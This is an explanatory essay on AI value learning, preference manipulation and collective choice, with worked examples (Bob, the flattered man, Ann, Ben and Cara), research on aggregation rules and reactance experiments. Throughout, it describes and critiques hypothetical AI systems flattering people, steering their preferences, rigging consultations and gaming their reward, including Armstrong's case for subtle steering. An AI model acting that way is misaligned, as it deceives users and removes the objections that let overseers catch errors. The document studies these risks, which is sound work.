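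In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, his scores total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he asked it not to.

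Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives such a system could have. Several refer to how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | It ignores earlier objections, so it gives free rein to manipulation |
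| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to everything after | It can lock in old views and leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed under inaction | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | It may leave little to do except nothing |
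| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | It still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one state which the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the state, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

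A system judged by a person's initial values can still change that person, even though it gains nothing by changing the values it is judged by. Derek, a character whom Carroll and his co-authors adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, though he would then score every step at −10.

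In the case of the man with the specification, the system's choice depends on which of his states is used to judge the outcome. If his final state is used, his objection counts as 1 and flattery wins with a score of 4.9. If his initial state is used, his objection counts as 4 whatever the system does. Proposing the specification outright then scores 2, flattery 1.9 and consultation 1, so the system does nothing, which scores 3. Using his initial state therefore removes the reason to consult him as well as the reason to flatter him. ParetoUD also leads to inaction here, because his initial state is one of those that must approve.

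A myopic system might be worse than either, since it can flatter someone in a single reply but needs several to consult them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises interest now but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it. But looking ahead also gives a system time to make up for what it loses by changing someone, as it did with Bob. *MONA* (2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with approval that takes a longer view. It proves that such a system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, though it can still have one to control the current approval, so it could still gain from a compliment that wins approval immediately.

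Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting influence on people's preferences rather than permitting or forbidding all of it. They argue that such influence is unavoidable and not always bad, and that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Under their proposed budget, designers compare the preferences they expect at each step under the system's policy with those they expect under a baseline policy, and limit both the gap at any step and the total over time. In the flattery example, the man's objection shifts from 4 to 1, a gap of 3, whichever method the system uses. A limit of 2 would rule out both methods and a limit of 3 would allow both, because the budget measures only the size of the shift. Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the result afterwards, and that the system not add to factual errors that shape preferences.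 These rules would exclude many lies, but they might allow flattery that contains no factual claim and leaves the man pleased with the outcome.

Guarding people's existing values too closely can also harm them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate. Suppose a woman's concern for privacy has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 on some scale, but her assistant's estimate is still 0.4. If the pull moves her half of the way to the estimate, and the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way to her, her concern falls to 0.5 while the estimate rises only to 0.42. The researchers warn that this can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances, and that people may keep trusting an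 assistant because it agrees with them. Their results come from equations and simulations which assume that some set of values suits each environment best, so they don't show how large the danger is among real users.

### Steering people towards a safe specification

In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong suggests that if designers were confident that a specification was fairly safe, they might want the system to shift the person's preferences subtly towards it. When a reader asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that the shift would compensate for their impulse to reject a machine's account of their preferences, which otherwise makes the specification unstable. He expects people's other preferences to stop the system from forcibly rewriting them, so the suggestion covers only gentle methods. But subtle methods are harder to resist than forcible ones because people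 are less likely to notice them.

The reader preferred to let people rebel, and to change the specification if that is what they think they want. In time, people might learn that being capricious with the system does them little good. But if they discovered that the system was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

The second point is an argument about risk, so its strength depends on the numbers. Suppose discovery would raise the man's objection to 8, giving flattery a score of 6 − 8 − 0.1 = −2.1. Flattery then does worse than consultation if the chance of discovery is above about 13%. But the system could also respond by hiding the flattery better, so the risk of discovery gives people the least protection from the systems that are best at manipulating them.

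Armstrong's condition that the specification be safe is harder to meet than it looks, because a person's "no" is one of the few signs that a specification is wrong, and steering him toward acceptance removes that sign. If the system has made a mistake and the specification is really worth 1, flattery leaves the man with 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, when leaving him alone would have given him 3, and it makes him less inclined to complain. The designers would need strong evidence of safety that doesn't depend on his acceptance.

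Armstrong and his reader both allow for involving the person in the construction. Armstrong imagines the system producing a first version and refining it through further interactions. Unlike flattery, consultation lets the man correct the draft. If his corrections add more than 0.9 points to its value, consultation scores higher than flattery even by the system's own measure. A system that is already certain of its draft will expect no such gain, so it is important that the system stay unsure. Experiments are needed to find out whether taking part also makes people less likely to reject the result.

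A system can also steer people while consulting them. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A system that chooses the questions can choose ones whose answers suit it. Similarly, the first description of liposuction could determine what Armstrong's imagined person thought of it. Someone who helps write their own specification this way may end up with the system's first draft while feeling more strongly that it is their own.

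### What would an uninfluenced person say?

One remedy is to measure the objection by what the person would have said without the system's influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a note in an envelope. If the designers tell a system to maximise the reward that someone will write on the note in an hour, the system can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had they never turned it on, writing its own note achieves nothing, because doing so gives no information about what that person would have written. The same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

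Using the objections people would have if the system hadn't influenced them removes the gain from flattery, but it suits some objections better than others. It works for a man who thinks the system has overestimated his love of bacon, since he had a view about bacon before the system existed. It works badly for someone who objects to hearing their values from a machine, because without the system they would have had nothing to reject. The designers therefore have to imagine a person who hears the specification but whom the system hasn't otherwise influenced, and decide who delivers it, in what words and when. A patient may mind less when a nurse presents the draft than when the software does, and neither response is uninfluenced.

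Designers could instead score the system by what the person would say after a fair consultation. If the person would then object with a strength of 1, the system can skip the consultation and still score 6 − 1 = 5. In the career simulation, a program with a counterfactual rule of this kind already had the mother's answer, "banker", and went straight for the money. It scored 9.9, while a program that had to walk over and ask her scored 9.5. Skipping the consultation does no harm if its only purpose is to learn the answer. But a man who minds not being asked still objects with a strength of 4, so he gets 2 while the system records 5.

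The designers could require the consultation, but they would then need rules for how the system may behave during it. Researchers who evaluate chatbots have drafted such rules, but the rules conflict. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, deducts points if an assistant uses subtle tactics, such as unrequested counterarguments, to steer users away from a stated value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with chatbots can disempower people, does not count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the chatbot's view and feels that the new position is authentically theirs. A counterargument that a patient didn't request but later welcomed could lose points under the first standard and count as genuine moral learning under the second.

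Relying on what feels authentic is risky, because people may not notice that a system has influenced them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and that the shift was still there 14 days later. The paper suggests that users might be unaware of the influence. A patient's sincere report that nobody swayed her is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that she wasn't influenced.

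The mathematics cannot settle this either. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep every number in Bob's example and change only the story, so that the influence seems desirable. Whether a change in someone is an improvement sometimes depends on facts the model leaves out. Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision. They note that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor, and that comparing with no intervention fails people whose existing preferences come from something like addiction. The man who ate salads to please his family raises a similar difficulty, since his family influences him even without any intervention.

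The designers can still stop the system from choosing the standard by which it is judged. A hospital could decide in advance that a nurse will read each draft to the patient and let her amend it, and that the software will count only the objections she makes at that meeting. Flattering the patient after the meeting would then not lower the count, but flattering her beforehand still could, so the hospital would also have to decide what the software may say to her before the nurse arrives.

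## Theory for groups: what a constant objector does to a collective choice

A hospital that lets each patient amend the draft of her own values may still have to choose one policy for everybody. If one of its many patients objects to every policy, the effect of her objection depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision.

### Three patients and three policies

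Suppose the hospital is considering three policies, X, Y and Z, for how its software talks to patients about their values. Ann, Ben and Cara score each policy against having no software, which scores 0 for all of them. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cara | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Cara objects equally to all three policies, but she would be content without any software, so her position is not constant rejection in the strict sense.

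If the hospital adds up the scores, the totals are 0, 1 and −2, and Y wins. Without Cara they are 10, 11 and 8, and Y wins by the same margins. As with the one-person penalty, her objection can only matter when "no software" is also an option. Y beats that option by one point. If Cara's objection to each policy were 12 points instead of 10, Y would total −1 and the hospital would do better to buy nothing. Her objection can therefore stop the software if it exceeds the 11 points that Ann and Ben gain from Y, but it does not affect which policy the hospital picks.

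Maximin selects the option whose worst-off person does best. Cara is worst off at −10 under every policy, so the three policies tie and Ann's and Ben's scores make no difference. Leximin settles such ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, who gets 2 under X, 5 under Y and 1 under Z, so Y wins again. In approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable. If that means a score of at least 5, Ann votes for X and Y, Ben votes for Y and Z, and Y wins with two votes. Cara votes for none of them, which has the same effect as not taking part. Under a unanimity rule, the hospital may adopt only a policy that nobody finds worse than the status quo, which excludes all three.

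A constant objection doesn't cancel out of every formula. Nash welfare, for example, is the product of everyone's gains, and it favours options that leave nobody with very little. For Ann and Ben alone, the products are 16, 30 and 7. Multiplying each by Cara's −10 gives −160, −300 and −70, so Z, which had the smallest product, now has the largest. Economists avoid this by applying the rule only where nobody's gain is negative.

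Each of these calculations also assumes that the hospital knows Cara's scores, which comparisons among X, Y and Z alone would not reveal.

### When a tenth of a point decides

If Cara instead finds Z slightly less objectionable and scores it at −9.9, the totals become 0, 1 and −1.9, so Y still wins. Z would win only if she preferred it to Y by more than 3 points.

Designers often distrust raw totals, because people who use bigger numbers get more influence. A common remedy is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for their least favourite option to 1 for their favourite:

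rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.37 | 2 |

Z now wins easily, because Cara's tenth of a point counts for as much as the seven points between Ann's best and worst options. When Cara scored all three policies at −10, the formula would have divided zero by zero, and the designers would have had to leave her out or give her the same number three times. Either way, Y would have won. Cara therefore has no influence when her scores are exactly equal, but a full share as soon as they differ at all. This is a serious fault when scores are noisy, because someone with no real preference will seldom give three identical scores, and rescaling can give their accidental differences as much weight as another person's real preferences.

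Some other rules are just as sensitive. Maximin and leximin both switch to Z, because Cara is the worst-off person and Z is slightly better for her. Majority voting between pairs of policies also switches to Z. Ann and Ben rank the policies in opposite orders, so Cara's faint preference gives Z a two-to-one majority over both X and Y.

Philosophers of moral uncertainty face the same problem with theories in place of people. Someone unsure which moral theory is true may want to weigh the theories' verdicts, but the theories share no unit of measurement. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) proposes giving every theory the same range of scores between its best and worst options, so a theory on which the options barely differ gains influence just as Cara did. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), prefer to equalize the variance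 of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If X, Y and Z are the only options, Z wins under this method too.

Jacob Ross argued in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that a person deciding what to do can set aside a theory that ranks all options equally, because it gives no reason to choose one over another. Armstrong's advice about equal disagreement follows the same reasoning. But MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) points out that a theory on which nothing has any value may give options no scores, rather than equal ones. An average that includes an undefined number is itself undefined, so even slight confidence in such a theory could leave the whole calculation without a result. Patients can also decline to give scores. If Cara says "Don't ask me to score these" and a clerk enters −10 three times, or 0 three times, the clerk has made a decision for her that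 could determine whether the hospital buys the software.

Measuring each person's range over more options can make rescaling less erratic. If the hospital adds "no software" to the list, Cara's scale runs from −10 to 0, and her preference for Z shrinks to a hundredth of that range. The rescaled totals are then 1 for no software, 1.29 for X, 1.48 for Y and 1.14 for Z. Y wins again. Adding "no software" changed the winner from Z to Y, even though "no software" itself came last.

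This dependence on a losing option breaks one of the conditions in the best-known theorem about collective choice. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) considers rules that turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group. When there are three or more options, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
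- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Adding raw scores avoids the problem because scores contain more information than rankings, but this works only if a point means the same for Ann as for Ben. Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are just two options, such as software or no software. With three or more policies to rank, a designer has to give up at least one condition or defend a way of comparing people's scores.

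### Who may veto

Many philosophers would look for a rule between unanimity, which lets Cara block everything, and addition, which lets Ann and Ben outvote her. Under such a rule, a veto would depend on the reasons for it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed for it. In the example, Cara makes the sacrifice, so the question is whether she has grounds to refuse it.

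T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His test compares a person's burden under one principle with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. If the hospital must choose among X, Y and Z, Cara has no better alternative to point to. Ben could complain that another policy would give him 5 points more than X, and Ann could complain that another would give her 3 points more than Y or 7 more than Z. (Scanlon doesn't use numbers like these.) The largest complaint against Y is therefore smaller than the largest against X or Z.

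The result changes if the hospital can do without the software. Y leaves Cara 10 points worse off than no software would, while no software leaves Ann 5 and Ben 6 points worse off than Y. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up, so Cara's is the strongest and she can reject Y, even though Y has the higher total. But he assesses burdens by what people in a given position would have reason to want, so strength of feeling is not a burden in itself. Ten points of anger count for little if Cara just dislikes computers, and for much more if the software stores intimate facts about her where her employer might find them.

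John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) explains why people can disagree without anyone having reasoned badly. Under free institutions, sincere and careful people keep arriving at different religious and moral views, because the evidence is complex and their different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Rawls calls this reasonable pluralism. He looks for basic political principles that all reasonable citizens could accept for their own reasons. He counts people as reasonable if they accept that careful people will disagree and are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them when others do. By this standard, Cara could be reasonable in rejecting X, Y and Z, but not in refusing every possible arrangement for living with Ann and Ben.

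Gerald Gaus comes closest to Cara's case in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Each member of the public ranks the proposed rules on a matter by their own values and also compares them with having no rule at all. A rule is eligible only if everyone ranks it above having none. If one person ranks every proposed rule below having none, no rule is eligible, and none has authority over everyone on that matter. Gaus can accept this on many matters, where people may go their own way. For basic matters such as violence, he argues that people need shared rules so much that almost anyone who thinks it through would prefer a rule they dislike to having none. This argument is less convincing for a hospital's software, since patients managed without it for a long time.

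Philosophers have long complained that the word "reasonable" decides such cases in advance. If everyone who rejects the principles counts as unreasonable, then all reasonable people accept them by definition. Marilyn Friedman made this complaint about Rawls in *John Rawls and the Political Coercion of Unreasonable People* (2000), arguing that his account of legitimacy leaves out the consent of the people most likely to object to being coerced.

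Defenders reply that being reasonable depends on how someone treats other people, and that a reasonable person can still reject any number of policies. Jonathan Quong's *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004) adds that unreasonable people keep the ordinary rights of citizens, although those rights do not cover pursuing unreasonable aims. Giving everyone an unconditional veto is not neutral either. If Cara's refusal always prevails, Ann loses 5 points and Ben loses 6 because they are denied something they could reasonably want.

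These replies are good if the standard is fixed before anyone knows who will object. A company that writes a value-learning system has an interest in finding its critics unreasonable, and it could do so after the fact by treating their refusal as evidence of unreasonableness. A fair standard would have to allow that some people who accept the software are unreasonable too, such as a patient who agrees to a policy because it will humiliate another patient.

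### Disagreement that survives reflection

Perhaps Cara would stop objecting if she knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition, meaning what he wants in the relevant sense, is box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would choose after corrections like this one and much larger ones, such as years of moral growth in the company of others.

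Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. An objector who would resent the software and equally resent its absence is muddled, and Yudkowsky gives such opposition less weight. Cara would be content without the software, so her objection is not muddled and would count in full.

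People's volitions cohere where many of them agree strongly, without muddle or spread, and few strongly disagree. Unlike majority voting, this would take account of how strong and clear preferences are, and Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted preventing something to be easier than bringing it about, so that the system would act cautiously and take objections seriously. The attempt should fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

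These rules would help a large minority of objectors, but they give one person very little power against billions. In a passage he added within days, Yudkowsky demoted them from the system's starting procedure to a feature that humanity might choose later. He argued that a procedure that always requires compromise is nearly impossible to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to replace it.

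Yudkowsky admits that this leaves minorities exposed. If 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, he sees a real possibility that the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the rest. When a correspondent objected, Yudkowsky asked whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. The correspondent answered that minorities should have power over themselves, not over him. Yudkowsky sympathized but would not build this protection in. He reasoned that a collective procedure can later decide to protect individuals, whereas one that starts with fixed individual rights can never revise them. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he offers a "Last Judge", a person who may look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off but may not edit the outcome.

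The correspondent's suggestion works well if the hospital can apply Y to Ann and Ben and leave Cara alone. The three then get 5, 6 and 0, for a total of 11, which is better than any common policy. *a problem with the most recently published version of cev* similarly proposes that, for AI in general, each person should have meaningful influence over whether the system adopts preferences that refer to her. Exempting Cara fails if everyone must have the same policy, as with a rule for sharing scarce beds, or if she also minds Ann using the software. The designers could disregard preferences about other people's lives, but they would then also disregard Cara's wish that other patients not be mistreated.

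Yudkowsky accepts that some people would reject the outcome anyway. If he himself disagreed with it, he writes, he might have missed a reason, the extrapolation might be wrong, or he might be "an ornery guy who would find fault" whatever it did. He would have no duty to change his mind, because the result has no moral authority. He also thinks that the system should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning. This would spare them from being told by a machine what they value, but nobody could then use the explanation to spot a mistake. If the system predicted that humans would not want a mere machine to predict them, the attempt should end harmlessly. This lets humanity as a whole refuse to have its values extrapolated, but not Cara alone.

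All of this depends on people's volitions converging to some extent. They might, because people share a broadly similar psychology and many quarrels rest on mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, imagines someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness of heart. If he could see all his own emotions, he would find much bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The proposal also doesn't need people to agree on everything. If nearly everyone wanted to avoid extinction but disagreed for ever about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and leave the toppings alone. If even the wish to avoid extinction failed to cohere, that would, according to the article, be a reason to suspect the method of extrapolation.

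One argument against convergence is that what someone hears first can affect the values they end up with, as in Armstrong's liposuction example. Years of reflection that began with a different book might end in different values. There are also many ways to make a person wiser, and no obvious fact about the person determines which is right. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes a more radical view, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, more knowledge will not reveal the correct weights, because there are none. Spizzirri argues that a system can keep a list of options that no other option beats in every respect, but to act it must pick one, and it can do that only by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or an appeal to human judgement.

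These arguments weaken detailed conclusions more than minimal ones. Two people who reflect and reach different views of equality can still both want to be alive. But a hospital's policy on discussing patients' values is more like the choice of pizza toppings, and for such choices the proposal mostly recommends letting people decide for themselves.

When people have to settle a remaining disagreement together, they could bargain. Arbital mentions a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally proposed for moral uncertainty. Delegates for each view negotiate in an imaginary parliament and can use their limited influence on what they care about most. The outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has a chance of becoming dictator.

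For Ann, Ben and Cara, this means Ann would choose X, Ben would choose Z and Cara would choose no software, each with a chance of one third. Ann and Ben could both expect 3 points and Cara about −6.7. Cara would therefore refuse Y, which gives her −10 for certain. But all three would accept a lottery with a 60% to 67% chance of Y and no software otherwise. By objecting, Cara gets roughly a one-in-three chance of having her way, in proportion to her share of the group. If the hospital ruled out "no software", she would get −10 with or without a deal and would have nothing to bargain for.

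The same starting point can give far too much power to people who want others to suffer. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this observation to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people would use dictatorial power to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a world worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator starting point. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that every plan to build an AI that does what a group wants has the same underlying problem. Cara does not pose this danger, because as dictator she would leave Ann and Ben at 0 and would gain nothing from making them worse off.

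### Rejecting on purpose

So far everyone has scored the policies honestly. Now suppose the hospital adds up the scores and Ben, who slightly prefers Z to Y, reports −1, 2 and 7 instead of 2, 6 and 7. Leaving Cara aside, the totals become 7, 7 and 8, so Z wins. Ben gains a point by pretending to dislike the other two policies. Pretending to dislike all three equally would have gained him nothing in a choice among them. Under unanimity without Cara, he could claim that X and Y are worse than no software, leaving only Z. Rules that give weight to rejection therefore give people a reason to fake rejection, usually of everything except what they want.

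*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this temptation among the people who compare answers for a reward model. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Two recent methods for learning from raters who disagree are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the trained system almost worthless to the group. The proof uses a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that in fact matters to nobody.

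The paper proves that, with k raters, any completely strategyproof method gets at most 1/k of the best achievable average welfare in the worst case. That is a third for three raters and 1% for a hundred. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As the paper puts it, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for all the others, and both of the fixed options may be bad. Many actual groups would lose much less than in the worst case.

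The researchers therefore settle for a method in which a rater gains little by lying. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. If three raters weight caution at 2, 5 and 6, the median is 5. If the third rater pretends to weight it at 100, the median is still 5, but the average rises from about 4 to about 36. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method judges each possible policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data.

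The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The result also requires that the system can vary the features independently, which would fail if, for example, more cautious answers were always longer. Adding raters makes the median more representative of the population, but it also increases a term in the error bound, so each rater then has to make more comparisons.

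A constant objector can change the median of a group's weights even though she doesn't change their sum. She dislikes every answer equally, so her weight for every feature is 0. Suppose Ann gives caution a weight of 5, Ben gives it −3, and Cara, the constant objector, gives it 0. The sum is 2 with or without Cara, so caution counts as good either way. But with Cara included the median is 0, so caution stops counting at all. Using the median protects the group against exaggeration, but it also lets someone who objects to everything cancel a feature on which the others disagree.

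### People who lose every vote

People can object to only half of the options, report this honestly and still never get their way. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives the simplest case: if the same 51% of voters agree in every round and the most popular option always wins, the other 49% never get their way. This happens only if people's disagreements are stable, because when opinions shift from round to round, so do the winners and losers.

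Researchers who study perpetual voting try to correct the imbalance by taking past results into account. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, describe rules that identify voters who were left dissatisfied by earlier decisions. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) explains one family of rules in which each person's vote gains or loses weight according to how often they have lost. Suppose five friends choose a restaurant every week. Three always want Italian food and two always want Thai, and each person's vote has a weight of 1 plus the number of times they have lost. In the first week Italian wins by 3 to 2. Each Thai vote then has a weight of 2, so Thai wins the second week by 4 to 3. If ties go to the larger group, Italian wins the next two weeks and Thai wins the fifth. Over five weeks the friends eat Italian food three times and Thai food twice, in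 proportion to the size of each group.

Chandak and colleagues turn this idea into a general guarantee. If a group makes up a share α of the voters, and its members all approve a common option in a share β of the rounds, they should be happy with about α × β of the decisions. If a fifth of a university department works on one topic and always backs candidates in that field, the department should hire at least one such candidate every five years. The guarantee applies to any group of voters who agree, so nobody has to list the minorities in advance.

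A group's satisfaction can be measured by a weaker or a stronger standard. The weaker one counts a decision if even one member approves it. If four voters make eight decisions, and two of the voters approve a common option every time, those two are entitled to four decisions. The weaker standard can be met with two decisions that only one of them approves and two others that only the other approves. The stronger standard requires that at least one member approve four decisions. Meeting it in full requires knowing all the votes in advance, and a hospital deciding month by month doesn't know them.

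The guarantees apply to voters who share an approved option, so they don't help someone like Cara, who approves of nothing. In the restaurant example, her vote would reach a weight of 6 after five defeats, but she would never give it to any restaurant. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) explains that perpetual voting is meant to keep people taking part by giving them a reasonable expectation that their preferences will prevail at some point. Cara can have no such expectation. Because unused weight accumulates, someone could also pretend to reject everything for a year and then use that weight on the one decision they care about.

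*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the idea to AI systems and suggests that they could reflect different people's values at different times. Its scoring scheme has three parts: a measure of how well things have gone so far for each person, a formula that combines these measures, and the times at which to take them. In one example, an assistant books dinners for five friends. After every ten dinners, the scheme counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant so far, and it multiplies all these counts together. With two friends, five dinners each gives 25 after ten dinners, while a split of nine to one gives 9. Serving one friend's favourite ten times and then the other's ten times gives 0, because the second friend's first count is 0.

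If one friend likes no restaurant, their count is always 0, so the product is always 0 too. Every schedule then gets the same score, however unfair it is to the other four. The designers would have to leave that friend out or use a different formula. Klassen and colleagues also point out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to manipulate people into wanting the same things.

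The hospital could give Cara a better chance by putting "no software this month" on the ballot every time. She would then have something to approve, and under a proportional rule, her third of the votes would entitle her to one month in three without software.

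## Experiments on telling people what they value

Cara is an invented patient, and Armstrong had no data for his guess that many people would deny a machine's account of their values. Psychologists who have studied related questions with real people have found that pressure makes people resist, but also that many accept descriptions of themselves that a researcher made up, and even defend opinions they never gave.

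### Resistance to pressure

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, reactance drives people to restore a freedom that is under threat. They may do the forbidden thing, start to find it more attractive, or get angry with whoever forbade it.

A typical experiment gives people the same advice in either forceful or mild wording. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies and finds an average correlation of 0.20 between forceful wording and reactance. If the two groups of readers are equally large and their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version will report more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Angrier readers were less persuaded, with a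 correlation of −0.23. Stressing the gains from following the advice rather than the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines 35 studies with 10,658 participants. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, all of the studies dealt with personal health, such as smoking and drinking. They therefore tested advice on how to behave, and descriptions of people's values may work differently. "You must drink less" threatens a freedom directly, while "You care more about your health than about wine" threatens one only if the listener expects somebody to act on it. A patient has good reason to expect that if her hospital will plan her treatment around the description.

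Some people are more prone to reactance than others. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, a study of students whose college makes them run with a tracking app, treats this proneness as a personal disposition, separate from how threatening the situation seems. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about how people usually respond to rules and advice. People with high scores may still object more in some situations than in others. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* combines 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and finds that highly reactant patients did better when their therapists gave them less direction, a large effect of about four-fifths of a standard deviation. The paper also notes that such people become less reactant in a receptive setting where nobody directs them.

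People's reactions might also depend on who delivers the message. Li and Shen (2022) gave 765 people health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, someone with the health problem, or an AI. The topic, either college drinking or sexually transmitted disease, affected how much reactance people felt and how they tried to restore their freedom. But the messages were again about health behaviour, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that described their values.

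### Made-up descriptions

In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same vague description. The students thought it described them well. Vague sentences fit almost anyone, so people can accept them without giving up any belief about themselves. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, call this effect well documented. They tested whether a made-up description from a supposed AI could also change people's moral choices.

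Participants decided which of two patients should get a donor kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more children to support. In the first study, 91 people made ten such choices and then read a statement, supposedly from an AI model, that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. The researchers had picked the statement at random. Participants then made the same ten choices again in a new order. Neither statement had a detectable effect, perhaps because people had settled on a rule during the first ten choices.

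In the next two studies, with 322 and 369 people, the description therefore came before any choices. It was also more pointed, telling people they cared more about one feature than about the other. In the third study, some participants read that the description came from a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows how often each group chose the patient who would live longer.

| Description | Second study | Third study |
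|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Cares more about life expectancy (AI) | 56% | 45% |
| Same, then asked whether they agree | 56% | not tested |
| Cares more about life expectancy (psychologists) | not tested | 60% |
| Cares more about dependents (AI) | 40% | 42% |
| Same, then asked whether they agree | 49% | not tested |
| Cares more about dependents (psychologists) | not tested | 42% |

The 60% after the psychologists' statement about life expectancy is the only figure that clearly differs from the groups given no description. The AI's version raised the figure from 45% to 56% in the second study, but a difference that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. In the third study, the difference was smaller and the evidence weaker. The description about dependents had no detectable effect, whether it came from the AI or the psychologists. These results are weak evidence that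 an AI's description can shift moral choices, and somewhat better evidence that it matters who gives the description.

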